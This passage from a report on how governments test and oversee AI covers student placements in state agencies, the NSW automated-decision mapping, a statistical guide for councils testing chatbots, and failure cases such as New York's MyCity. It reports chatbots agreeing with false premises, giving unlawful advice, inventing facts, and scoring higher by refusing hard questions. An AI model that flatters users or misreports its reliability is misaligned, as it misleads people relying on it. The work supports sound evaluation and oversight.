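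| Massachusetts and UMass Amherst | 28 students in two cohorts | A spring course and a summer internship | Paid internships, but the payer is not stated | A human resources chatbot was in use in 2026 |
| Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon | 6 graduate students, plus academic advisers | One degree project, plus continuing advice | Not stated | The advice continues; use of the students' tool is not stated |

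Other states have smaller programs. Government Technology's *UMass Students Showcase AI Tools Built for State Agencies* reports that Maryland placed 17 student interns in its agencies and that Yale students presented ideas on AI policy to Connecticut's governor.

The two Massachusetts programmes have produced 17 projects, none of which evaluated a product that an agency had bought. One, the sandbox, gives agencies somewhere to test AI. The other 16 are new tools that themselves need checking.

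### Mapping automated decisions in New South Wales

The NSW Ombudsman, an independent official who handles complaints about public bodies, wanted to know where the state was automating decisions. Agencies and councils had no specific duty to report this, so the Ombudsman paid researchers from ADM+S, a national centre that brings together several universities, to find out. The project covered AI and simpler software, such as programs that apply fixed rules to a licence application. It included chatbots, even those that make no formal decisions.

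For *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*, Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024) surveyed public bodies, searched official websites, annual reports and purchasing records, and interviewed officials for a few case studies. The project ran from January 2023 to March 2024. In the first survey, they asked about systems that were in use, recently dropped or planned within three years.

| | Asked | Answered | Systems reported to the researchers | Systems in the Ombudsman's final list |
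|---|---|---|---|---|
| State departments and agencies | 206 | 77 (37%) | 136 | 198 |
| Local councils | 128 | 35 (27%) | 77 | 77 |
| Total | 334 | 112 (34%) | 213 | 275 |

The last column is higher for departments because the NSW Ombudsman sent each one the answers from its area and asked what was missing, according to its report *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024). All of them replied, including departments that had not answered the researchers. The Ombudsman did not repeat this with councils, so their figure stayed the same.

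The figure of 275 systems is a minimum. iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector* reports that a search of public records found 702 more possible systems, though it also picked up internal software that the survey excluded. The researchers call their work a mapping rather than a count because a large agency might report one system with many functions, while a small council might list each function separately.

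The mapping also included a second, more detailed survey of some of these systems. Fewer than half of the systems had any legal input at the design stage, and the Ombudsman found little evidence of external or independent assessment. The office acknowledged that it did not know how agencies had tested each system or whether they monitored it for accuracy and bias. The project gave the state something like a first register of the systems, but no evidence that they worked.

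That was still a considerable achievement, since few departments had a single unit that knew about all their systems. The researchers presented the results to Parliament's AI inquiry on the day the Ombudsman published the report, according to ADM+S. Both the researchers and the Ombudsman concluded that voluntary reporting would never produce a complete register. The state has since made registration compulsory for AI, but not for automation that follows fixed rules, so the 2024 list may still be the best public record of many of those simpler systems.

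### What governments gain

The most obvious benefit is recent technical skill at a low price. The Burnes Center for Social Change's *Gen AI Product Development Fellow*, an advertisement for a 2026 post, offers $32 an hour for 35 hours a week over 23 weeks, or about $25,800 in total. An agency also has to spend staff time on supervision, but it can start a placement within months, much sooner than it could fund a permanent post. Competition is also strong, with more than 200 students applying for the UMass programme's 14 places in 2026.

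It helps to keep early experiments cheap because many of them fail. One state AI leader told Govern For America that about half of the state's 10 to 15 pilots had succeeded. When a student prototype turns out to be useless, the agency at least avoids signing a long contract for something similar.

Academics can also publish findings that a vendor would not, such as those on FactSheets and on Gemma's bias. In the NSW mapping, Weatherall and colleagues report that one council ran a side-by-side test of two companies' number-plate cameras for street parking and found neither satisfactory. Other councils might never have heard of this result without the researchers.

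Working with a university doesn't guarantee independence from vendors. Amazon Web Services mentored every UMass team in 2026 on using its products, according to UMass Amherst (2026). Carnegie Mellon advised Pennsylvania during a trial of ChatGPT that the state ran with OpenAI. When the governor announced the results at the university, the audience included several students who had accepted jobs at OpenAI. This doesn't show that anyone's advice was biased, but a team that Amazon has trained is unlikely to advise an agency to use a competitor's product, or no AI at all.

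### Short placements and lasting systems

A placement usually ends before the tool it produced has been in use for long. Majji's chatbot went live six months after his placement finished, and only because the state kept paying him. He now works for a company that sells technology to governments. If the chatbot starts giving outdated answers, the transport department will need someone else who understands how it works.

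This will be a bigger problem for some newer projects. In 2026 one UMass team worked on a chatbot that gives health inspectors the relevant regulations during an inspection. It will be part of a platform for all 351 of the state's local health departments. The students were due to deliver prototypes by the end of the summer, but the regulations will keep changing after that.

The universities have tried to reduce the knowledge lost when students leave. Northeastern planned for each new cohort to continue the previous one's projects, and UMass brought back three of its 2025 students as mentors in 2026. These measures are sensible, but a new student who takes over a chatbot still has to learn why the previous team built it that way.

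Policies also go out of date. The Paragon students drew on California's SB 1047, which they described as recently passed, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. An official who knew the field would spot this immediately, but a small city might have borrowed the students' work because it had no such official.

Some of this work also depends on temporary funding. The Australian Research Council funds ADM+S, and the Ombudsman paid for the mapping as a single project. Govern For America proposes that charitable foundations pay for fellows until legislatures fund permanent posts. This could help a state get started, but the state's checks on AI would then depend on a foundation's priorities. The UMass programme looks more secure because it is part of a state initiative with $100 million in public funding.

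### Access and confidentiality

Researchers need governments to give them access to the AI systems they use. *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (Frueh, 2025) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who points out that academics are keen to work with governments because they can study AI in real settings. The need for access also gives universities a reason to stay on good terms with the agencies they examine.

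The evidence from the NSW mapping is limited because taking part was voluntary and the researchers could not check most of the answers. The Ombudsman has powers to compel information but did not use them, partly because of university ethics rules. The office did not want to seem to be pressuring anyone to answer. Some officials worried that even naming a system could create a security risk. Others said informally that disclosure might attract unwanted scrutiny or calls to stop using a system.

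The researchers also agreed to keep councils' names out of the survey results and to let interviewees remove compromising details from draft case studies. These promises probably persuaded more people to talk. But a resident can't use the survey to find out whether their council automates decisions, and a council that wants to learn from the parking trial may not know whom to contact. There is no evidence that the researchers softened their conclusions, and the Ombudsman noted that some agencies might disagree with the case studies.

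Officials with authority inside government can get better answers than academics who can only invite a response. The NSW health ministry gave a patchy response to the researchers' survey. In February 2024 it ran its own mapping through its normal process for requesting information, and every part of the health system it asked replied. It may work best for academics to design the questions and an office with legal powers to send them.

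By November 2025 the state's information and privacy regulators were doing some of this work themselves. The Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Desktop Review of AI or ADM use within AIGs and PMPs* (2025) examined what agencies disclosed about AI and automated decisions in their public documents. A desktop review can't reveal a system an agency has never mentioned, but it doesn't need anyone's cooperation.

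### Who should judge whether a system is safe?

Having a student draft a policy is fairly low-risk. San José's officials can read each of Paragon's questions, remove the bad ones and ask a lawyer about the rest. A student's judgement that a system is safe is much harder to check, because an official would have to examine or repeat the test to discover that the student had asked only easy questions.

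For example, two UMass students built a chatbot for human resources staff, and one of them reports in an account by UMass Amherst that it reached 97% accuracy. The account does not describe the test, so the figure is no more informative than the 90% that one city vendor claimed. The students also had an interest in the result because they had built the chatbot. The lack of better evidence may not matter much for the chatbot's present job, since staff who get a wrong answer about salary grades can follow its links to the original documents, and the mistake is usually easy to correct.

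Another UMass team built a chatbot that guides new call centre staff at the state's unemployment office. If it were also 97% accurate and staff asked it 1,000 questions a week, they would get about 30 wrong answers a week. New staff would find these hard to notice, and a caller who is told the wrong deadline could lose a payment. An official who is responsible for unemployment benefits and has the authority to delay the launch should decide whether 30 is acceptable. A student could still write many of the test questions and count the errors.

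The published terms of these programmes give no student or academic the power to stop a launch. That is reasonable for a 20-year-old on a summer internship, but a government still needs an official who can understand the student's results and act on them. It is also hard to know how good the results are, because the accounts of these programmes come mostly from the universities and governments that run them, and none includes an independent evaluation of the students' work.

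### Do placements produce permanent staff?

Supporters of these schemes can reply that the placements help agencies recruit. Many state employees are close to retirement, and a student who has worked in an agency is more likely to consider a career there. In December 2024 UMass Amherst reported that most of the first Northeastern cohort, so at least seven of the 12, had gone on to work for state agencies, though that count includes interns as well as full-time staff. The state kept on three of the 14 UMass students from 2025, also as interns, which is reasonable since all 14 were in the middle of their degrees.

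Govern For America offers more continuity through its two-year fellowships. It placed nearly 100 fellows between 2018 and April 2025, or roughly 14 a year across all the governments it works with. That figure counts placements, not the people who stayed. The fellows worked in fields as varied as public health and early childhood, so only a few can have worked on AI assurance.

These numbers support the claim that placements bring young people into government, but they don't show that any of the recruits now check AI systems as their job. The three UMass students stayed on to keep working on their own projects, which is useful to the agencies but gives the students more experience building tools than finding faults in them. Massachusetts could change this cheaply by placing a few students each year in its AI Center of Excellence to test tools that others have built. It would then have some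 experienced candidates when it next had the money for a permanent tester.

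## How can a small team test a generative AI system before launch?

Three or four people can test a chatbot before launch with a spreadsheet and about 85 hours of combined work. Most of those hours have to come from staff who know the service, and only a few from anyone who knows about AI. The example here is an invented council chatbot that, like Derby's Ali, answers tenants' questions about repairs, rent and eviction. The same approach works for a tool that drafts case notes, except that the team tests it on recorded conversations instead of questions.

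### Decide what would count as a failure

The team begins by writing down what the chatbot is for and which mistakes it must not make. For a housing chatbot, those might include giving the wrong deadline for challenging an eviction, telling a homeless family that the council has no duty to help, and treating a gas leak as a routine repair. The council could launch with a few lesser errors, such as out-of-date phone numbers. A housing manager should write the list, because which errors are tolerable is a decision about the service.

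The manager should set the pass mark at the same time, because people who have spent a year on a chatbot will be tempted to accept whatever it scored. The National Center for State Courts' *Responsible by design*, a training session for US courts, covers how to choose an acceptable error rate based on the tool's use, its audience, the harm an error could do and how often people make mistakes at the same task.

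A team can easily measure the human error rate by giving call-centre staff some of the same questions, and the rate may be higher than managers expect. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits on difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. Caseworkers without AI help averaged 49%, while guessing would have scored 20% to 25%.

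### Collect real questions and write the right answers

The best test questions are ones that tenants have already asked. Staff can take them from call logs, emails and web chats, removing the names but leaving the wording and spelling unchanged. They should then pick 200 at random, since people who choose by hand tend to favour clearly worded questions.

A random sample will contain very few rare but serious questions. If one enquiry in 200 is about eviction, a sample of 200 would be expected to include only about one. The team therefore needs a separate set of perhaps 50 high-stakes questions, with its own score.

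Past mistakes are another good source of test questions. Gosciak and colleagues chose topics for their bank of 770 questions partly from federal data on errors in food benefit cases. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and two experts confirmed each answer. Drafting with a language model saves time, but the questions are usually clearer than those a worried tenant would write.

Some test questions should have answers that change over time. When reporters asked the chatbot of California's fire agency about a wildfire, it said the fire was 50% contained, a figure that was six days old, when the fire was 85% contained, according to The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025). Outdated seasonal information was also a recurring complaint about Indiana's state chatbot, according to the state's *Ask Indiana Feedback Analysis*. A housing team could ask for this year's rent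 levels or the phone number for emergency repairs at Christmas.

Before they see the chatbot's answers, housing officers list the two or three points that a good answer to each question must contain, and anything it must not say. For a question about refusing a rent increase, the points might be how to challenge the increase, the deadline, and where to get advice. A second officer checks each list. If the two officers disagree, the council has found a rule that its staff apply inconsistently.

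If each list takes ten minutes to write and five to check, 200 questions take 50 hours. This is the largest part of the work, but the council can reuse the lists until its rules change. It should not share them with the vendor, which could otherwise correct those 200 answers without improving the rest.

### Run the test and mark the answers

One person enters each question in a new conversation, so earlier answers can't influence later ones, and saves each reply with the date and the model version. The team has to test the finished product with the council's own web pages and settings.

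Two officers then mark every answer as correct, incomplete, wrong or dangerous, without seeing each other's marks. Ideally, neither has worked on the project. A third person settles disagreements. If there are many, the marking rules are probably unclear, and the team should rewrite them and mark again. The rules should cover awkward cases, such as an answer that is true but leaves out the deadline. Markers should count refusals separately, because declining harder questions can raise a chatbot's accuracy score.

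### What 200 answers can establish

Suppose the officers find 12 wrong answers in 200, an error rate of 6%. A different 200 questions would probably give a slightly different rate, so the team also needs a 95% confidence interval, the range of true error rates reasonably consistent with the result. Here it runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%.

The simplest way to calculate an interval is to multiply the share of wrong answers by the share of right ones, divide by the number of answers, and take the square root. Doubling the result gives the margin on either side, here about 3.4 percentage points. This method is unreliable when errors are rare. The 3.5% to 10.2% range comes from a refinement called the Wilson interval, which shifts the range upwards. Free online calculators can calculate it. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many questions.

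The interval affects where to set the pass mark. A council that wants the whole interval below 10% could accept at most 11 wrong answers in 200, so this chatbot would narrowly fail. With a 5% limit, the council could accept only three.

A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If a chatbot makes no errors in 300 test answers, its true error rate could still be near 1%. This figure comes from the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of answers. A chatbot that gets one answer in 100 wrong would still get a perfect score about one time in 20, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.05. If tenants asked that chatbot 50,000 questions a year, it would give about 500 wrong answers.

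Comparing two groups of residents takes much more work. The council might want to know whether tenants who write in limited English get worse answers than fluent writers. To distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 6%, it needs about 745 answers for each group. The formula has three steps:

1. For each group, multiply the share of wrong answers by the share of right ones, then add the two results.
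2. Divide by the square of the difference between the two error rates.
3. Multiply by 7.85. This number gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

The table shows the marking time if each of two officers spends five minutes on an answer.

| Test | Answers to mark | What the result would show | Staff hours |
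|---|---|---|---|
| One sample with 12 errors | 200 | The true rate is probably between 3.5% and 10.2% | 33 |
| One sample with no errors | 300 | The true rate is probably below about 1% | 50 |
| Two groups, 3% against 10% | 400 | Whether one group gets much worse answers | 67 |
| Two groups, 3% against 6% | 1,490 | Whether one group gets twice as many wrong answers | About 250 |

Few small councils could spare 250 hours. Asking each question in both fluent and limited English can reduce the work, because the chatbot will often get the same hard questions wrong in both versions. If it got 2% of the questions wrong in both, about 435 pairs would be enough, which would take 145 hours. A council could instead look only for large differences and admit that it might have missed smaller ones.

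### Misleading questions, hostile users and new models

Tenants often ask a chatbot to confirm something false, such as "I'm two weeks behind on rent, so my landlord can change the locks, right?" A chatbot that tends to agree with people may say yes. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that Beagle Plus, a legal chatbot in British Columbia, at first reinforced the common but mistaken belief that private car sales are always final. The UNC School of Government's *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites* reports that New York City's chatbot wrongly confirmed that employers could fire workers for complaining about sexual harassment. Housing officers are the best people to write test questions with false premises because they hear the local myths every week.

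To find the most dangerous errors, the team should ask the same question many times, since the answer can vary each time. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply one time in ten, a single attempt will miss it 90% of the time. Twenty attempts have an 88% chance of revealing it.

Some users will also try to "jailbreak" the chatbot, which means tricking it into an inappropriate or harmful reply. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that safeguards stopped all 508 attempts among about 26,500 questions in two public pilots of the UK government's assistant. The rule of three doesn't help here, because attackers keep changing their approach until something works. A council can try a few dozen well-known tricks itself. If the chatbot can look up tenants' accounts, the council should also pay a security specialist to test it further.

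The team should repeat the test after every change of model. Beagle Plus went from 70% accuracy with GPT-3.5 to 90% with GPT-4, but a change could also make answers on a particular topic worse. It helps to compare the old and new answers one by one. Suppose the new model fixes seven errors but introduces three, reducing the total number of errors from 12 to eight. That improvement could be luck, because ten coin tosses would split seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time. The three new errors still deserve attention, especially if any are about eviction.

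### Alaska's probate chatbot

Alaska's court system tested its chatbot in a similar way and found the marking hard to sustain. The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) helps people with probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reports that the court planned to finish the project in three months, but it took well over a year. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said AVA needed to be "100% accurate", but no test of this kind can confirm that it is.

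The team wrote 91 questions, such as which form to use to transfer a dead relative's car. Staff put each question to AVA, recorded the answer, and judged its accuracy and clarity. LawDroid, which built AVA, then adjusted the system, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers.

Testing found serious problems with AVA. It was supposed to use only the court's own material, but when asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, though the state has none. Trials with users also found a problem that an accuracy score would have missed. Bereaved people were tired of condolences and didn't want more from a chatbot.

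The 91 questions took too long to run and mark, so staff reduced them to 16, or 15 according to the podcast. They kept some questions that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones, and some basic ones that they expected people to ask often. If two people each spent five minutes marking every answer, one round of 91 questions would take about 15 hours of staff time. The court ran several rounds, and a lawyer could easily need more than five minutes to check an answer about probate.

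The short list is a sensible check after each small change, but it is poor evidence of overall accuracy. Even if staff had picked the 16 questions at random, a perfect score would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 17%, compared with about 3% for a perfect score on all 91. LawDroid had also adjusted AVA in response to the longer list, so AVA would probably do better on those questions than on new ones. The court would have learned more by testing AVA on new questions just before launch and keeping the short list for routine checks.

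The court kept its standards but scaled back its goals for AVA. It had hoped that AVA could replace a conversation with its helpline staff, but Marz said the team was no longer confident of that. AVA launched in January 2026 with links to its sources. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* tells users to check every answer against the linked pages, though many people will use AVA because they find those pages difficult. The court also keeps transcripts and may ask outside organisations to audit them.

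### Published error rates

Few public bodies publish a measured error rate. Only seven of 45 AI tools in civil and family justice and advice services had any public evaluation, according to *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns* (St John's College, Cambridge).

GOV.UK Chat is a useful national example. The Government Digital Service reports that the system's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published government content, and many of the answers that failed were partly correct. In the first pilot, staff scored 1,084 answers, which is more than most councils could manage but enough to detect fairly small changes.

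The assistant also answers only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% figure covers only the questions it answers, about 79% of questions within its scope get an accurate reply. The Government Digital Service doesn't say how many answers the 90% is based on or give separate results for benefits, tax and visas.

Kingston is one of the few councils to have published an accuracy figure. It aimed for 85% accuracy in the transcripts produced by Magic Notes, a transcription tool for social workers, and reported more than 96%, according to the LGA. Setting a target was good practice, but the account omits how the council measured accuracy and how many recordings it checked. If it counted words, a half-hour conversation of 4,000 words could contain up to 160 errors. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" could reverse what someone said about their safety.

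Kingston gave no figure for the summaries, which matter more because they go into the case record. It found that transcripts were inaccurate when people had limited speech or the sound was poor. Many people who need social care have difficulty speaking, so the average is least informative about the people most at risk of harm.

### Swapping gender in care records

An accuracy test can miss unfairness, particularly when the problem is what a summary leaves out. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, used a method that councils could copy on a smaller scale. It took 617 descriptions of older people's needs from a London council's records and used a language model to make a version of each with the gender swapped, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and nothing else of substance changed. Four models then summarised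 both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

Because the man and woman in each pair had the same needs, any consistent difference in how they were described must have come from the model. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences in topics or wording. Google's Gemma played down women's health problems. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair, it wrote that the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but that the woman with the same history had "health complications".

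Both those summaries are true, so a reviewer who checks only for false statements would pass them. Invented diagnoses were very rare, with 18 across all the summaries, and Rickman concludes that Gemma mainly omitted women's problems. A council should therefore have a social worker list the needs in each record, then count how many appear in the summary.

Llama 3 and Gemma were small models from 2024, and all the records came from one council, so the results don't show whether a current product has the same bias. The study also didn't test whether social workers would give women less care after reading the summaries. But the two models differed despite being similar in age and size, which is a good reason for a council to test the model it is buying.

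A small team could run a smaller version of this test. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* used only 50 patient notes, swapping the gender in each and running the model 10,000 times in total. A council could summarise 50 pairs of records, once per record, and have two social workers each mark all 100 summaries. At five minutes a summary, the marking would take about 17 hours of staff time and could reveal a large bias. The council should use records without names in a secure system, and leave out any whose meaning depends on the person's sex, as Rickman did.

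### Using one AI model to grade another

An AI grader can make larger tests practical. The team gives it the question, the housing officers' list of required points and the chatbot's answer, and asks which points the answer omits or contradicts. Two officers would need 333 hours to mark 2,000 answers. A grader could do it in minutes, but the team would first have to check the grader against answers that people had marked.

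Suppose the team checks the grader on the 200 answers from the housing test. The officers found 12 errors, and the grader flags nine of them, along with five correct answers. It has missed a quarter of the errors, and more than a third of its flags are wrong, even though the share of answers it flagged (14, or 7%) is close to the true error rate of 6%. As with Revenue NSW's model, an overall score would be misleading, because a grader that approved every answer would agree with the officers 94% of the time.

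Twelve errors are also too few to check the grader reliably. A grader that finds nine of 12 could catch anywhere from 47% to 91% of errors in general. Officers can get a better estimate by deliberately writing 50 wrong answers, such as replies that give the wrong deadline or omit an exception, and counting how many the grader catches.

The grader is most likely to mislead when it makes the same mistakes as the chatbot. If both models have learned the same myth about tenants' rights, the grader may mark a wrong answer correct, particularly if it has no list of required points. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings* describes a similar concern about circularity when language models assess which tasks they can perform. Using a grader from a different company may help, but the two models could have been trained on much of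 the same text.

Rickman's study shows why it is worth testing the grader itself. Rickman considered three automated tools for scoring how positive or negative a text was. One scored the original records differently when only the gender was changed, so he dropped it. The scores from the two he kept were almost uncorrelated. These tools were simpler than today's language models, but a council can run the same check by giving its grader answers that differ only in the tenant's name.

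The Government Digital Service combines automated tools with subject experts. A small council could do the same by having officers read every answer that an automated grader flags, every answer to a high-stakes question, and a random sample of the rest. If the model behind the grader changes, the team has to check the grader again.

### Who should do each step

Most of the testing suits caseworkers better than AI specialists, who may not notice when a fluent answer leaves out an exception to a housing rule.

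| Step | Best person | When to get specialist help |
|---|---|---|
| List unacceptable errors and set the pass mark | Service manager | An analyst can explain how many errors the limit allows |
| Collect questions | Call-centre or front-desk staff | An analyst draws the random sample |
| Write and check the right answers | Two caseworkers | A lawyer settles disputed rules |
| Run the questions | Any careful member of staff | A programmer can automate more than a few hundred |
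| Mark the answers | Two caseworkers | Rarely |
| Write misleading questions | Caseworkers | A security specialist tests systems that hold personal data |
| Compare groups of residents | Caseworkers mark the answers | A statistician designs the comparison |
| Set up an AI grader | Data specialist | Caseworkers check its marks |

A basic test might take a day of the analyst's time. A council without an analyst could borrow one from public health or ask a university. The manager who set the pass mark should decide whether the chatbot has met it.

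### When staff will check the output

If staff will read the AI's suggestions before using them, the council should also test how well staff catch mistakes. Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers 45 questions each. Of the caseworkers, 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

Caseworkers whose suggestions were at least 96% right answered 76% of questions correctly on average, compared with 49% for those without suggestions. But they would have scored at least 96% by accepting every suggestion, so they must have rejected many correct ones. Wrong suggestions cut caseworkers' accuracy on easy questions by two-thirds, even though people working alone did best on those questions. The real chatbot that inspired the study got 85% of its questions right, so its users would see wrong suggestions fairly often.

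The researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up during the test, and some may have paid less attention than they would with a real client. Still, the results are a strong reason not to assume human review will catch errors. A council could give 20 officers 20 questions each, with four deliberately wrong suggestions, and count how many wrong answers the officers would have passed on.

### Why time-saved surveys don't measure accuracy

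Pilots of AI tools for staff usually measure how much time people say they saved. Somerset Council's trial of Magic Notes involved 20 staff, according to Workplace Journal's *Somerset Council rolls out AI to cut admin for social workers* (2025). Social care practitioners reported saving about 11 hours a week, and 95% of users wanted to keep the tool. In the trial of Minute, the government's transcription tool, users rated how likely they were to recommend it at 8.5 out of 10 on average, the LGA reports.

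These surveys can help a council decide whether staff will use a tool, but they can't show how often it is wrong, because a social worker who misses an invented detail will report the same saving as one whose notes were perfect. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* describes a vendor-commissioned evaluation of Magic Notes by two Alan Turing Institute researchers. The 91 staff gave the tool an average rating of 4.26 out of 5. In interviews, some said that it made assumptions about people's needs or added details that nobody had discussed, but the article reports no error rate. Global Government Forum reports that social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study had caught false reports of suicidal thoughts, and that they spent anywhere from minutes to hours checking.

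Staff may also misjudge the time saved. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a tool that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claims in Colorado. Eight officials worked on 200 past claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Reviewers compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them. All eight found the tool useful and half thought it saved time, but the measured saving averaged four seconds a claim, which could easily be due to chance. The reviewers found no clear improvement in quality.

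Comparing AI-assisted work only with old files would also have overstated the tool's effect, because officials' questions improved even without it. Reviewers preferred the questions that officials wrote without AI during the trial to those sent when the claims were first processed, by 56% to 26%. The officials in the trial may have been more skilled than average, had more time, or taken more care because they knew they were in a study.

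The trial was small and used an older model. The tool did seem to help two officials who said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and it might be more useful during a backlog. A council can't run a trial like this for every product, but it could add a basic accuracy check to a pilot like Somerset's. Each of the 20 staff would supply two recordings, with people's consent, and a colleague would compare the finished notes with what was said. Checking 40 notes would take 20 hours at half an hour each. If the check found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 7%, but the council would learn more about accuracy than it could from a survey.

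## Who notices when a deployed system fails?

Some of the best-documented AI failures in state and local government came to light with help from journalists, a government lawyer, an agency's IT monitoring and a police inspectorate. No agency in these cases found the problem by routinely checking what its AI had written. The longest-running failure was MyCity, a New York City chatbot that told business owners they could do things that were illegal. The city kept it online for 22 months after reporters exposed the errors.

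### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in September 2023 to answer questions about running a business. It used Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, reported how it answered questions that a small business owner might ask. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It’s Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024), the chatbot said employers could take workers' tips, businesses could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances.

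Mayor Eric Adams left the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city labelled it a beta product and warned people not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot after this whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. An adviser to the mayor compared the chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that improved with use. Real users reveal problems that testers miss, but shopkeepers who followed the chatbot's incorrect advice would have broken the law themselves.

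The city later improved some of the chatbot's answers and seems to have limited the questions it would accept. In March 2025 it expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general. In December 2025, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* found that the answers were still unreliable. When auditors asked how a business should dispose of its rubbish, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer to the same question. It failed to answer a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". The auditors warned that such failures could most affect people with learning disabilities or limited English.

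The city cut the chatbot to save money. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' coverage and suggested the cut. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February. Half a million dollars is about 0.004% of the $12 billion budget gap Mamdani was trying to close, and City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes the chatbot as a symbol of waste.

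A test before launch would very probably have caught the chatbot's worst errors. An official who enforces the rules on tips or vouchers could have written the relevant questions in a few minutes. The team would have needed to ask each question several times, because the answers varied. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs and got a flat no, while reporters who asked twice in the same words got two very different replies. The city says it did test the chatbot, but the only record of the 2023 test it gave the auditors was a one-page summary, which had too little detail to show whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

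The mayor knew about the chatbot's errors within days of the reporters' story, so testing alone would not have been enough. The city also needed an agreed error rate at which it would switch the chatbot off, and an official with the authority to do it.

### Three failures by staff using general AI tools

The other cases involve general-purpose AI tools that employees used in their work. In Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court on the risks to a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's information regulator, OVIC, found that the worker's report played down those risks. It presented a doll as a sign that the parents provided "age-appropriate toys", although the father's use of that doll was one of the reasons for concern. The team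 manager signed off on the report. About a week after it went to the court, a lawyer for the department noticed its odd language and weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report, replaced it and notified OVIC. The errors did not change the outcome for the child.

In March 2025, a data breach at the New South Wales (NSW) Reconstruction Authority, which runs a programme for homeowners affected by floods, resulted from a contractor's use of ChatGPT rather than from an AI output. The contractor uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows. The agency's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* confirms that the spreadsheet contained personal information about 2,031 people, including dates of birth and sensitive health information. The agency has found no evidence that anyone outside it has obtained the data from ChatGPT.

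An official told a parliamentary hearing that internal IT monitoring had detected the file (Butcher, 2026, *New details emerge on RA data breach*). But the contractor had used a personal account and at first handed over the wrong files. The responsible minister was not formally told until July, and residents were not told until October. In its first public statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the NSW Reconstruction Authority attributed the delay to working out whose data was in the spreadsheet. That explains part of the delay, but a brief early warning would have let people watch for scams during those seven months.

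The third case concerns West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham. In October 2025 it gave a local safety group a report on the risks of admitting fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv to a match at Aston Villa. The report described the club's most recent UK match as a November 2023 game against West Ham, but no such match took place. The chief constable told MPs and inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. The chief inspector wrote to the Home Secretary that another interviewee had traced the error to a Microsoft Copilot search (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*). The force then acknowledged, in a letter published by UK Parliament, that its intelligence manager had used Copilot to research the club's last UK match.

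AI was only part of the problem. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and linked only the invented match to Copilot. Several of the others exaggerated what Dutch police had said about earlier disorder in Amsterdam. The safety group had already advised against admitting away fans eight days before it received the report. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee later saw confidential evidence that Copilot had contributed to more of the force's claims. Checking a list of past fixtures would have exposed the invented match in a minute or two. But Cooke found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and that the unit's commander for the event had no part in preparing the report.

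### Who found the failures

| Failure | Who noticed | How long it took | What had failed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity's unlawful advice | Reporters | About six months after launch | The city's own testing |
| Victorian court report | A department lawyer | About a week after the report went to court | The team manager's review |
| NSW data upload | The agency's IT monitoring | Not stated, but residents heard after seven months | IT policies that banned the upload |
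| West Midlands' invented match | Inspectors, through an interviewee, traced it to Copilot | About 11 weeks | Senior officers' approval |

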